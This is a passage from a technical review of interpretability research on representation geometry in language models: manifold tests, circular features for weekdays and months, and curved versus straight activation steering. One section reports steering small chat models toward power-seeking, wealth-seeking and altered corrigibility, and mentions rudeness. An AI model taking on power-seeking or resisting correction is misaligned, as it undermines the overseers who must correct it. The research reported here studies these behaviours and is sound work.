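Their null hypothesis is that the tokens around a given token come from a manifold with at least a certain reach. The slope should then stay the same as $r$ grows, so they rejected the hypothesis if the slope changed significantly. They also tested a more permissive hypothesis, the fiber bundle, which allows extra dimensions at small scales, as in the strip. The slope may then fall as $r$ grows, so they rejected this hypothesis only if the slope rose significantly. Both tests used a p-value threshold of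 0.001.

| Model | Tokens | Reject the manifold | Also reject the fiber bundle | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0 | 108 | 5 |

These numbers do not fully support the paper's title. At a threshold of 0.001, the test should reject a true hypothesis by chance for about one token in a thousand, or about 165 tokens across the four models. It rejected the hypothesis for 195. Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing. If so, the evidence is stronger than this comparison suggests. But if the p-values in their lists of tokens are uncorrected, only seven of them would survive a Bonferroni correction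 at 5% within each model. Seven exceptions would still refute the claim that every neighbourhood is smooth, but they would not show that irregular tokens are common.

The differences in local dimension are a separate argument against a manifold, because a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and the middle half of GPT-2's small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. Some of this spread must be estimation error. Llemma's figure of 4,096 is also hard to take literally, since it equals the width of the model. With a slope of 4,096, the radius would need to grow by only 0.25% to include 32,000 tokens instead of one. A more natural reading is that a token's neighbours are all about equally far from it.

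Robinson and colleagues infer that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. They prove that irregularities in the token table can persist into the output of a generic transformer under certain conditions, but they do not measure the effect on answers. Their test covers only the token table, and activations deeper in a model could have a different structure.

### Sheets that meet along an edge

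One alternative to a manifold is a stratified space, which consists of smooth pieces, possibly of different dimensions, joined together. Mackey and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis itself implies such a space. Suppose a model has four features, each with its own direction, and every text contains at most two of them in positive amounts. Each of the six pairs of features gives a flat sheet. Three sheets meet along each feature's direction, like pages at the spine of a book, and no neighbourhood of a point where they meet looks like a flat plane.

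So activations could fail a manifold test because they are sums of a few directions, with no curvature. Robinson and colleagues note that a rejection does not establish which alternative is true. To find out more, researchers have mostly studied particular concepts for which they know what shape to expect.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues wanted to distinguish a circle from two ordinary features plotted against each other. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are, respectively, the latitude and longitude of places, and dog breeds with one direction each. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. If one coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, for example, the other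 must be 0.8 or −0.8.

They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, grouping feature vectors that had high cosine similarity to each other and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They found circular arrangements of days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and of days of the week and months in Mistral 7B.

However, a representation can meet this definition without forming a continuous circle, because seven separate points at the corners of a heptagon also have dependent coordinates. Engels and colleagues did report a sign of continuity. Mentioning an early time of day moved the representation of a weekday towards the previous day, and mentioning a late time moved it towards the next.

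Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. They found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekdays about as much. The model does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the circle. This is good evidence that the arc from Monday to Tuesday does not represent the passage of Monday. A smooth curve drawn through the averages for the seven days is therefore an interpolation, and the claim that it represents something needs separate evidence.

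### When cosine similarity gives distance along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of what distance along such a curve means. The paper defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. The theory assumes that each value has its own vector of length one, which changes continuously with the value. It also assumes that the cosine between the vectors of two values a short distance $\delta$ apart is $g(\delta^2)$, where $g$ is a smooth function that decreases from 1. The same $g$ must apply everywhere, so the cosine for two dates one day apart must be the same in March as in October.

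The rest is a short calculation. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2g(\delta^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,\delta^2,$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the vector for the value $z$. A small step of size $\delta$ in the feature therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,\delta$ among the vectors. Adding up the small steps along a path gives the theorem, which says that the length of a path on the manifold is the length of the corresponding path in the feature times this constant. On a unit circle, for example, $\cos\delta\approx1-\delta^2/2$, so $g'(0)=-1/2$ and the constant is 1.

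The theorem concerns many small cosines added up along a path. It doesn't imply that a single cosine between distant values measures how far apart they are, since a curve can bend back towards itself. It also doesn't apply to a concept with separate values, such as the weekdays if they are seven separate states, because no continuous path connects them.

To test the theory, Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes between vectors along those links. For dates, in vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, route length had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. The fit was weaker for colours on a colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay too far apart.

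Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model trained on recent text could plausibly separate recent years more finely. But they changed the scale after the original one had failed, and any curve of finite length has a scale on which the distances fit perfectly, which is the length along the curve. The theory makes a prediction that could fail only if the researcher fixes the feature's distances in advance. The logarithmic scale would pass such a test if the same formula worked for a model released in another year, with that year in place of 2019.

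### Comparing candidate shapes

Supervised multidimensional scaling, a method from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compares several shapes on the same data. Each shape comes with a rule for how far apart two labelled activations should be. For dates, with the year running from 0 to 1, three of the seven rules give these distances:

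| Pair of dates | Line | Circle | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January and 1 April | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 January and 1 July | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 January and 31 December | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For each rule $d$, the method looks for a matrix $W$ that projects the activations $x_i$ into three dimensions so that their distances match the rule, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\big)^2,$$

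where $y_i$ is the label of activation $i$. It then applies $W$ to activations left out of the fitting and computes the stress, which is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared target distances. The shape with the lowest stress wins.

Tiblias and colleagues used prompts that gave a date or time for each of three people and ended in an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". In all five instruction-tuned models they tested, a circle best fitted the activations for dates at the end of the prompt. When the question was who was born in a particular season, clusters fitted best, although the prompt contained the same kind of dates. Durations fell on a line with a logarithmic scale. The best-fitting shape therefore depends on both the question and the concept.

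A low stress means less than the name "manifold" suggests. If a circle fits, some projection maps the activations to the sine and cosine of the date, which is equivalent to two successful linear probes. Different projections of the same activations can also fit different shapes, which may be one reason the scores were often so close that the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. They suggest that a model might have several valid geometries for one concept. The stress was much higher with shuffled labels, so the method does not find shapes in just any data.

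### Shapes that come from word statistics

Circles could arise without serving any function in the model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. Their main assumption is translation symmetry. For months, this means that the strength of association between any two depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so April and June should be as strongly associated as September and November.

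Four seasons are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that a season's association is 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite one. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table of associations is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate such a table, so the eigenvectors of $M$ give the coordinates of the words. After centring, the largest eigenvalue, 0.9, belongs to both (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Using these as axes puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle. The remaining eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.3 and moves the seasons alternately up and down in a third dimension.

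With twelve months, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines that complete one cycle a year, two cycles a year and so on. If the association fades smoothly with distance, the slowest have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two principal components show a circle and the later ones add faster oscillations. For an open sequence such as historical years, the same reasoning gives a curve with two ends. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely match those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models.

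Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors still arrange the months in a circle, in the right order, after all associations between one month and another are deleted. They used a table of associations for 25,000 words and vectors with 1,000 dimensions, and left out "May" because it has other meanings. The information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The circle also appeared when they kept only the months and a few highly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

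Finding the circle of months in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model uses it, for example to do calendar arithmetic. The same is true of the hierarchical geometry that Nava and Wyart found in word2vec. A model could still use a shape that it inherited from its training text, but only experiments on the computation itself can show whether it does.

### Whether the model computes with the shape

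Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that require counting forwards from a day or month. They intervened on the circular representations and concluded that the circles are the basic unit of the computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later reached a different conclusion about a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February.

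The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. Feucht and colleagues first used an optimisation method to find the small subspace that carries the result at layer 18. Copying the part of the activation in this subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Over all sums, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. Copying from a month question into an addition problem never produced a month, and it produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100.

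The copied information also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both lead to March. A circle of twelve months would put 3 and 15 at the same point, so it could not have carried this information. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the position of the month's name. But at the end of the prompt, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

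The results of the two sets of interventions are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Replacing the circular part of the activation for "August" with that for "May" gives the model a different starting month. Its answer should then change whether it rotates a circle or adds numbers, so the change doesn't show which method it uses. The same limitation applies to an experiment by Tiblias and colleagues, in which noise in the two-dimensional subspace that fitted the dates reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace contains information the model needs. Showing that the shape matters requires a result that would be expected if the model used the shape but not if it computed the answer another way, as with the sums of 3 and 15.

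Curves can in principle help with computation. Suppose a model stores a quantity $z$ between 0 and 1, and a later layer has to detect when $z$ is near 0.5. On the straight line $h=z$, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily. On the curve $h=(z,z^2)$, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $z-z^2$, which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Modell and colleagues suggest that this is why models bend a one-dimensional quantity through several dimensions.

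The best-known case of a model using a curve in this way comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the line, although its input consists of tokens, not characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that the activations represent this count along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve relative to the one for the line width, so that the two align when the end of the line is near. Tracing how the model transforms the curve gives much stronger evidence that the model uses it than finding the curve alone would.

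A model's activations can lie on a curve while the model uses only a straight direction through it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B by asking which of two numbers is larger. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but swapping their components along a single direction was enough to change the answer. The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds it along another, nearly orthogonal direction, which gives a plane with one axis for each number. Neurons then compare the numbers, first within limited ranges and then overall. Copying activations from the pair (60, 10) into the pair (3, 10) made the model answer 3, because the copied activations carried the result that the first number is larger. The paper limits its conclusion to comparison, and other tasks may use the same curve differently.

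### Separating straight and curved components

Mackey and colleagues propose a test that does not require guessing the shape in advance. If an activation is a sum of features with fixed directions, changing the amount of a feature moves the activation along that feature's direction. The activation therefore lies in its tangent space. For example, the point (3, 0) on a ray along the first axis has the tangent direction (1, 0), and projecting the point onto this direction leaves it unchanged. On a circle centered at the origin, the vector to each point is perpendicular to the tangent there, so the projection is zero. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear components and leave the curved ones in the normal space.

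The test depends on where the origin is. Moving the circle's centre to (3, 0) puts one of its points at (3, 1), where the tangent is horizontal. Projecting that point onto the tangent direction gives (3, 0), which has 90% of the point's squared length. Mackey and colleagues argue that the origin is not arbitrary in a transformer, because RMSNorm measures lengths from it. That justifies the choice of origin but doesn't guarantee that circles are centred there. Mackey and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic.

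They first tried it on a small network with 16-dimensional activations, trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network used two circles for the addition and straight directions for the list. Keeping only the tangent component preserved the list but reduced accuracy on the addition to chance. Keeping only the normal component preserved the addition but badly damaged the list. This is a very clean result, but the circles were nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep the circles and directions at right angles to one another, and probably neither is true of a large language model.

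In a language model, researchers also have to estimate the tangent space. Mackey and colleagues found the main directions of variation among neighbouring input token vectors and used the model's derivatives to map them to the layer of interest. In the small network, this estimate was much more accurate than one based on neighbouring activations at that layer, because some of those neighbours belonged to different sheets. But the method relies on neighbourhoods in the token table, where Robinson and colleagues' estimates of dimension varied widely.

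They applied the method to three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and used a linear readout called the J-lens to measure how well the tangent and normal components each revealed relevant words. The J-lens depends partly on how the model behaves off the manifold. In Qwen2.5 7B, the tangent component did at least as well as the whole activation on all six sets of tasks. On intermediate steps of arithmetic, the normal component did better than the whole activation in OLMo-2 7B, while in LLaMA-3.2 3B either component alone did worse. The arithmetic results are consistent with numbers having curved representations, but they differ between models. The J-lens also detects only content that a fixed linear map can turn into words, so it would miss a curved component that the model uses in some other way.

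## Steering along a curved path as a test of the manifold

Activations can lie on a curve that the model does not use, and steering is a possible test of whether it does. If the model uses the circle of weekdays, moving an activation along it from Monday to Thursday should make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way. A straight line between the same endpoints leaves the circle, so the answers along it should be out of order or make no sense. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and got the predicted results. But some of their results would appear even without a meaningful curve.

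### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues asked a model questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt after layer 28, near the end of the network, and kept its 64 largest principal components. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer to get one centroid per answer, then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid. The spline is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

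They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the predicted probabilities of the seven weekdays, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability and fitted another spline. After this step, ordinary distance is proportional to the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\big\|,$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no outcome in common.

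They compared the two curves in three ways. First, they correlated distances along the output curve with distances along the activation curve, and also with straight-line distances between activations. Second, they steered from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs departed from the output curve. Third, they reversed the procedure by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. An R² of 1 means the activations found lie exactly on the activation curve.

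| | Correlation with output distance: along the curve / straight | Departure from the output curve: curved / straight steering | R² with the activation curve: path found from outputs / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

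Steering along the curve does better in every comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are images of the same underlying conceptual geometry, and that steering should aim to find the right geometry rather than the right direction.

### How labels produce a correlation of 0.999

For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues joined the centroids in the order of their labels, which is enough to produce a very high correlation. Suppose the centroids of the 91 ages were unrelated and all one unit apart, and the outputs were also unrelated and equally far apart. If we join both sets in numerical order with straight segments, ages 20 and 50 are thirty steps apart on both paths, and ages 20 and 80 are sixty. The correlation is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if both paths visited the ages in the same random order. The straight distance between centroids would be one unit for every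 pair, so it could not vary with the distance between outputs. The correlation of 0.999 for letters and ages is therefore hardly evidence of shared geometry.

The weekday and month results depend less on labels, because the activation centroids were ordered by their angles in the plane of the first two principal components, and that order might not have matched the calendar. But earlier work had already found these circles. If two loops pass through the same days in the same order, fairly even spacing is enough to produce a high correlation.

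The comparison with straight distances is also uneven, because it compares straight distances between activations with distances along a curve between outputs. If the model is confident, its prediction for age 20 has almost no overlap with its predictions for 50 or 80, so its Hellinger distance from each is close to 1. Age 80 is twice as far from 20 as 50 is only when distance is measured along the output curve. A fairer test would compare straight distances between activations with straight distances between outputs.

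Wurgaft and colleagues also tested structures that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary nouns to the points of a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with random walks of 2,048 words. Distances along the fitted surfaces had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight distances. Steering along one axis of the surface changed the position on the grid in that direction and barely changed the other coordinate. The method therefore extends to two dimensions and to new structures, but the surfaces were again fitted using the known grid coordinates.

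The largest gap, 0.996 for distances along the curve and 0.06 for straight-line distances, comes from a small network trained on video of a car in a valley. But the "output" in that experiment was a set of probabilities computed from the distances between an activation and the centroids for each position. Since the probabilities were computed from the activations and not from the frames the network predicts, the result is weak evidence about those frames.

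### Ordered answers without a meaningful curve

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, a pattern they call "teleportation". But the curve passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model answers "Tuesday" at Tuesday's centroid, any path through the centroids in calendar order will produce the answers in calendar order.

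A simple calculation shows how little the jumps reveal about a circle. Suppose that each day's score is ten times the inner product of the activation with that day's centroid, and that every centroid has length one. The seven centroids could lie evenly on a flat circle, or each could have its own direction at right angles to the others. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the probabilities are:

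| Arrangement of the centroids | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 9% | 40% | 40% | 9% |
| Seven separate directions | 49% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 49% |

On the flat circle, the straight line also gives the days in order, since it passes through the same angles as the arc. The jump from Monday to Thursday happens when the days have separate directions and there is no circle. Llama's remaining layers are more complicated than this, and seven centroids can differ in up to six dimensions, so the real arrangement probably combines a circle with other differences. Even so, teleportation is not evidence that the straight line has left a circle the model uses.

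A better test would leave Wednesday's centroid out when fitting the curve. If the model still answered "Wednesday" at points between Tuesday and Thursday, the curve would have predicted a day it was not fitted to. If the days were instead seven separate directions, the model's answers would more likely waver between Tuesday and Thursday. Another useful control would fit the curve through the centroids in a scrambled order. If the answers followed that order too, they would show only that the model responds to the centroids.

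### A fitted curve as the standard of naturalness

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues found the nearest point $q$ on the output curve for each steered prediction $p$ and computed

$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

The sum inside the logarithm is an overlap that equals 1 when the predictions are identical. The score averages over 16 prompts and adds up the values at the 50 steps of each path. On average, straight steering scored 2.8 times as high as curved steering. For weekdays, the difference is small in absolute terms, since the totals of 0.34 (curved) and 0.93 (straight) correspond to typical overlaps of 0.99 and 0.98. For ages, the typical overlaps differ substantially, at 0.90 and 0.76.

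The measure treats a prediction as natural if it lies near a curve drawn through seven average outputs. But the model may never produce some predictions on that curve, and it may often produce predictions far from it. For example, when Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add larger numbers of days, up to twenty, the model became less certain, and the centroids formed circles stacked into a cylinder. A single circle of confident answers leaves out these uncertain predictions, though they are natural in the ordinary sense. Comparing steered outputs with the model's actual outputs on many prompts would avoid this problem.

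The two kinds of steering also replaced different amounts of the prompt's activation. Curved steering changed only the 64 principal components, while straight steering replaced the entire activation. The difference in scores could therefore come from the shape of the path, the amount of the activation replaced, or both.

### Straight and curved steering in the same 64 components

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) provide a better-matched comparison in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only 64 components for both the straight line and the spline. They also tested a path through the whole activation space. To find it, they trained a small network to place activations according to the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs, then searched for the shortest path under the metric this network defines. This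 method approximates the pullback metric and doesn't require labelling each prompt or deciding whether the concept forms a loop.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure, straight line in 64 components | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Departure, spline in 64 components | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Departure, learned metric, whole activation | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |
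| Final probability of the target, straight line or spline | 4.9% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Final probability of the target, learned metric | 20.2% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 78.5% |

The spline's advantage has almost disappeared. It is slightly better than the straight line for letters, slightly worse for months and ages, and the same for weekdays. This is the most important result for judging the original experiment, but it is not decisive, because neither path steered the model strongly and an intervention that does very little will also produce natural outputs. For weekdays, the target was the most likely answer at the end of only 29% of paths.

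The learned metric looks much better on weekdays and months, but its path replaced the whole activation. In 22 tests on weekdays and months, Oozeer and colleagues restricted the learned networks to 64 components, and the results were within about 0.001 of the straight line's. They also computed the pullback metric exactly for weekdays, and the resulting paths differed from the learned metric's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the learned metric is accurate. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths may agree because neither search moved far from it.

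If so, most of the improvement came from replacing the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation along a straight path would test this, and Oozeer and colleagues list that experiment as a follow-up. The two papers' results on full replacement differ, since in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment it was associated with the less natural outputs.

### From outputs back to activations

The reverse test is more informative than the correlations because the search did not use the activation curve. For each path, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 predictions along the output curve and adjusted a path through the first 32 principal components until the model's predictions matched those 20. A weekday prediction has only seven free numbers, so many different activations could have produced the same outputs. The adjusted path still ended up closer to the ordinary activations than the straight line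 it started from.

But Tuesday's centroid is a good way to produce Tuesday's usual output, whether or not a meaningful curve connects it to Wednesday's centroid. A search that has to pass through both days' outputs would therefore tend towards those centroids even if the days had separate directions. The R² also leaves out any error outside the directions that contain 99% of the activation path's variation, because Wurgaft and colleagues projected both paths onto those directions before comparing them.

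### A metric that makes empty regions expensive

Wurgaft and colleagues also describe curved steering as following shortest paths under a density-based metric. If $\rho(h)$ measures how common activations near $h$ are, a small step $dh$ has the length

$$\frac{\|dh\|}{\sqrt{\alpha\,\rho(h)+\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Steps through regions with many activations are short, and steps through empty regions are long. Unlike the pullback metric, this one does not depend on the model's output.

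Suppose $\rho=1$ on a circle of radius 1 and 0 elsewhere, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.01$. A step through empty space is then ten times its ordinary length, while a step along the circle is about its ordinary length. The arc from Monday to Thursday is about 2.7 long, compared with 19.5 for the straight line.

The result changes if the activations sit in seven small clusters with nothing between them, as Gupta and colleagues found for ordinary text. Both routes then pass almost entirely through empty space. Under the density-based metric, the route through Tuesday and Wednesday has a length of about 26, so the straight line is shorter. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the fitted spline and did not estimate the density, so they have not shown that their path would be the shortest under this metric.

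### A continuous quantity: the mean of a normal distribution

Weekdays are separate values, so it is unclear what should lie between them. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from one such distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

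They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predictions had a mean of about 500 but were much too spread out. Steering along a spline through the centroids kept their standard deviation closer to 100. This is a better test of naturalness than the weekday experiment because the target, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, does not depend on a fitted curve.

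It is less clear that the straight line fails because of curvature in how the model represents the mean. Sarfati and colleagues steered after the last layer, where a halfway point gives probabilities proportional to $\sqrt{P_0(y)P_1(y)}$, apart from the final normalisation. For two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, this formula gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The normalisation could only make it narrower. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, steering along the straight line would therefore not have widened the spread.

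Small imperfections in the predictions change this. If both predictions spread 1% of their probability evenly over the thousand possible numbers, their standard deviations rise only to about 105, but the standard deviation of the prediction halfway between them rises to about 190. Each prediction then gives a little probability to the numbers around the other's peak, and the square root magnifies it. This could explain the widening, in which case the curve would result from the predictions' tails.

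Sarfati and colleagues also observed the model without steering when the mean of the numbers in a prompt suddenly changed from 300 to 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. So the model itself leaves the curve of constant spread when moving between the two states. Wide predictions are undesirable if the aim is to change only the mean, but they are not unnatural for this model.

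### Curved steering without a known order

Nobody knows in advance what order the states of refusal or flattery should have, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only two groups of examples, with and without the behaviour. The method maps each activation to new coordinates that include products of the old ones, moves it in a straight line there, and maps it back, which produces a curved path in the original space. The mapping back can only be approximate, because some points in the new coordinates don't correspond to any activation. For example, if each number $h$ becomes $(h,h^2)$, the point halfway between the images of 0 and 2 is $(1,2)$, which is not the image of any number.

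Raval and colleagues tested two small chat models on multiple-choice questions and measured the largest increase in the probability of the target answer.

| Model and steering | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Self-awareness | Corrigibility (accepting correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, straight | 16% | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curved | 47% | 28% | 24% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, straight | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
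| Phi-3.5-mini, curved | 14.9% | 6.7% | 25.4% | 93.4% |

Results were mixed for open-ended answers, which another model scored. In Llama, straight steering did better than curved steering on three of four traits, including rudeness, where straight steering raised the score by 85.7 points and curved steering raised it by 26.1. In Phi, curved steering did better on two traits, worse on one and equally well on one.

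These numbers show that the curved method can have a larger effect, which is useful, but they do not show that it follows a manifold. A unit of steering strength means something different in the two coordinate systems, and the table does not include how much else changed. Straight steering may have had near-zero effects in Phi because it was too weak. Comparing the methods at the same effect on the target, as FishBack's evaluation did, would be more informative.

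The paper's direct evidence of curvature does not rule out a flat space. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They divided the shortest-path distance between two activations by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates, and took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But if a network reconstructs activations by tripling every compressed coordinate, the ratio is 3 everywhere even though the space is flat. If it triples only one coordinate, the ratio varies from pair to pair, and the space is still flat.

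In tests with artificial data on spheres, curved steering's advantage over straight steering grew as curvature increased. Greater curvature meant a smaller sphere, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so part of the advantage may come from straight steps that were too long for the smaller spheres.

### Unreliable steering with straight directions

Straight steering can also fail when every concept is a straight direction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the assumption that concepts have fixed directions but allow those directions to overlap. For each prompt, they define the axis of a cylinder as the difference between the activation with an instruction to express a concept and the activation without that instruction. A steering vector computed from many prompts has one part along this axis and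 another at right angles to it. They propose that the direction of the second part can help or hinder expression of the concept.

In tests with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B, researchers gradually removed the part at right angles to the axis. The concept then needed stronger steering to appear, but the text also remained coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034).

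Any vector can be split into a part along a given axis and a part perpendicular to it, so the cylinder itself is not much of a discovery. The low correlation is consistent with the hypothesis, but noise in judging when a concept has appeared could also produce it. The useful result is the trade-off between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent. A single steering vector can therefore work badly for some prompts because its direction is slightly wrong for them, so its failure is not evidence that the activations lie on a curve.

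### When a curve is worth using

Curved and straight paths between the same two centroids end at the same point, and in Oozeer and colleagues' matched comparison, both gave the target the same final probability. The curve therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday. It matters only for intermediate values such as Tuesday, and if examples of Tuesday are available, one can steer in a straight line to Tuesday's centroid.

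A curve becomes useful when it predicts activations for values that were not used to fit it. For example, one could fit a curve to means of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700, steer to 450, and compare the result with steering along the straight segment between the centroids for 400 and 500. If the curve gives a better distribution with the same components replaced, its curvature helps. The weekday and age experiments cannot test this because they fit the curve to every centroid. Sarfati and colleagues come closest, but they used probes instead of steering. They estimated the probe for a mean of 350 from its neighbours, and it closely matched the probe trained on that value.

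## Whether different models share the same geometry

A curve or direction found in one model may be missing from another model trained on the same text. Yao and colleagues insist that a finding describes only one training run until it recurs in others. A structure that recurs may reflect the language or the task, but the training algorithm can also produce it in each model, as Adam probably does with extreme coordinates. The comparison method can also make a structure appear to recur, because some methods find agreement between any two models.

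### Comparing tables of distances

Activations from models of different widths have different numbers of coordinates, so we cannot subtract one from the other. But we can give both models the same inputs and compare the distances within each. Suppose a model with one-dimensional activations puts "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" at 0, 1, 4 and 6, and a model with two-dimensional activations puts them at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 0). The distance from "cat" to "dog" is 1 in both models, while the distance from "cat" to "car" is 4 in the first and 3 in the second.

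| Pair | Distance in the first model | Distance in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 1 |
| car, bus | 2 | 2 |
| dog, car | 3 | 3.16 |
| cat, car | 4 | 3 |
| dog, bus | 5 | 5.10 |
| cat, bus | 6 | 5 |

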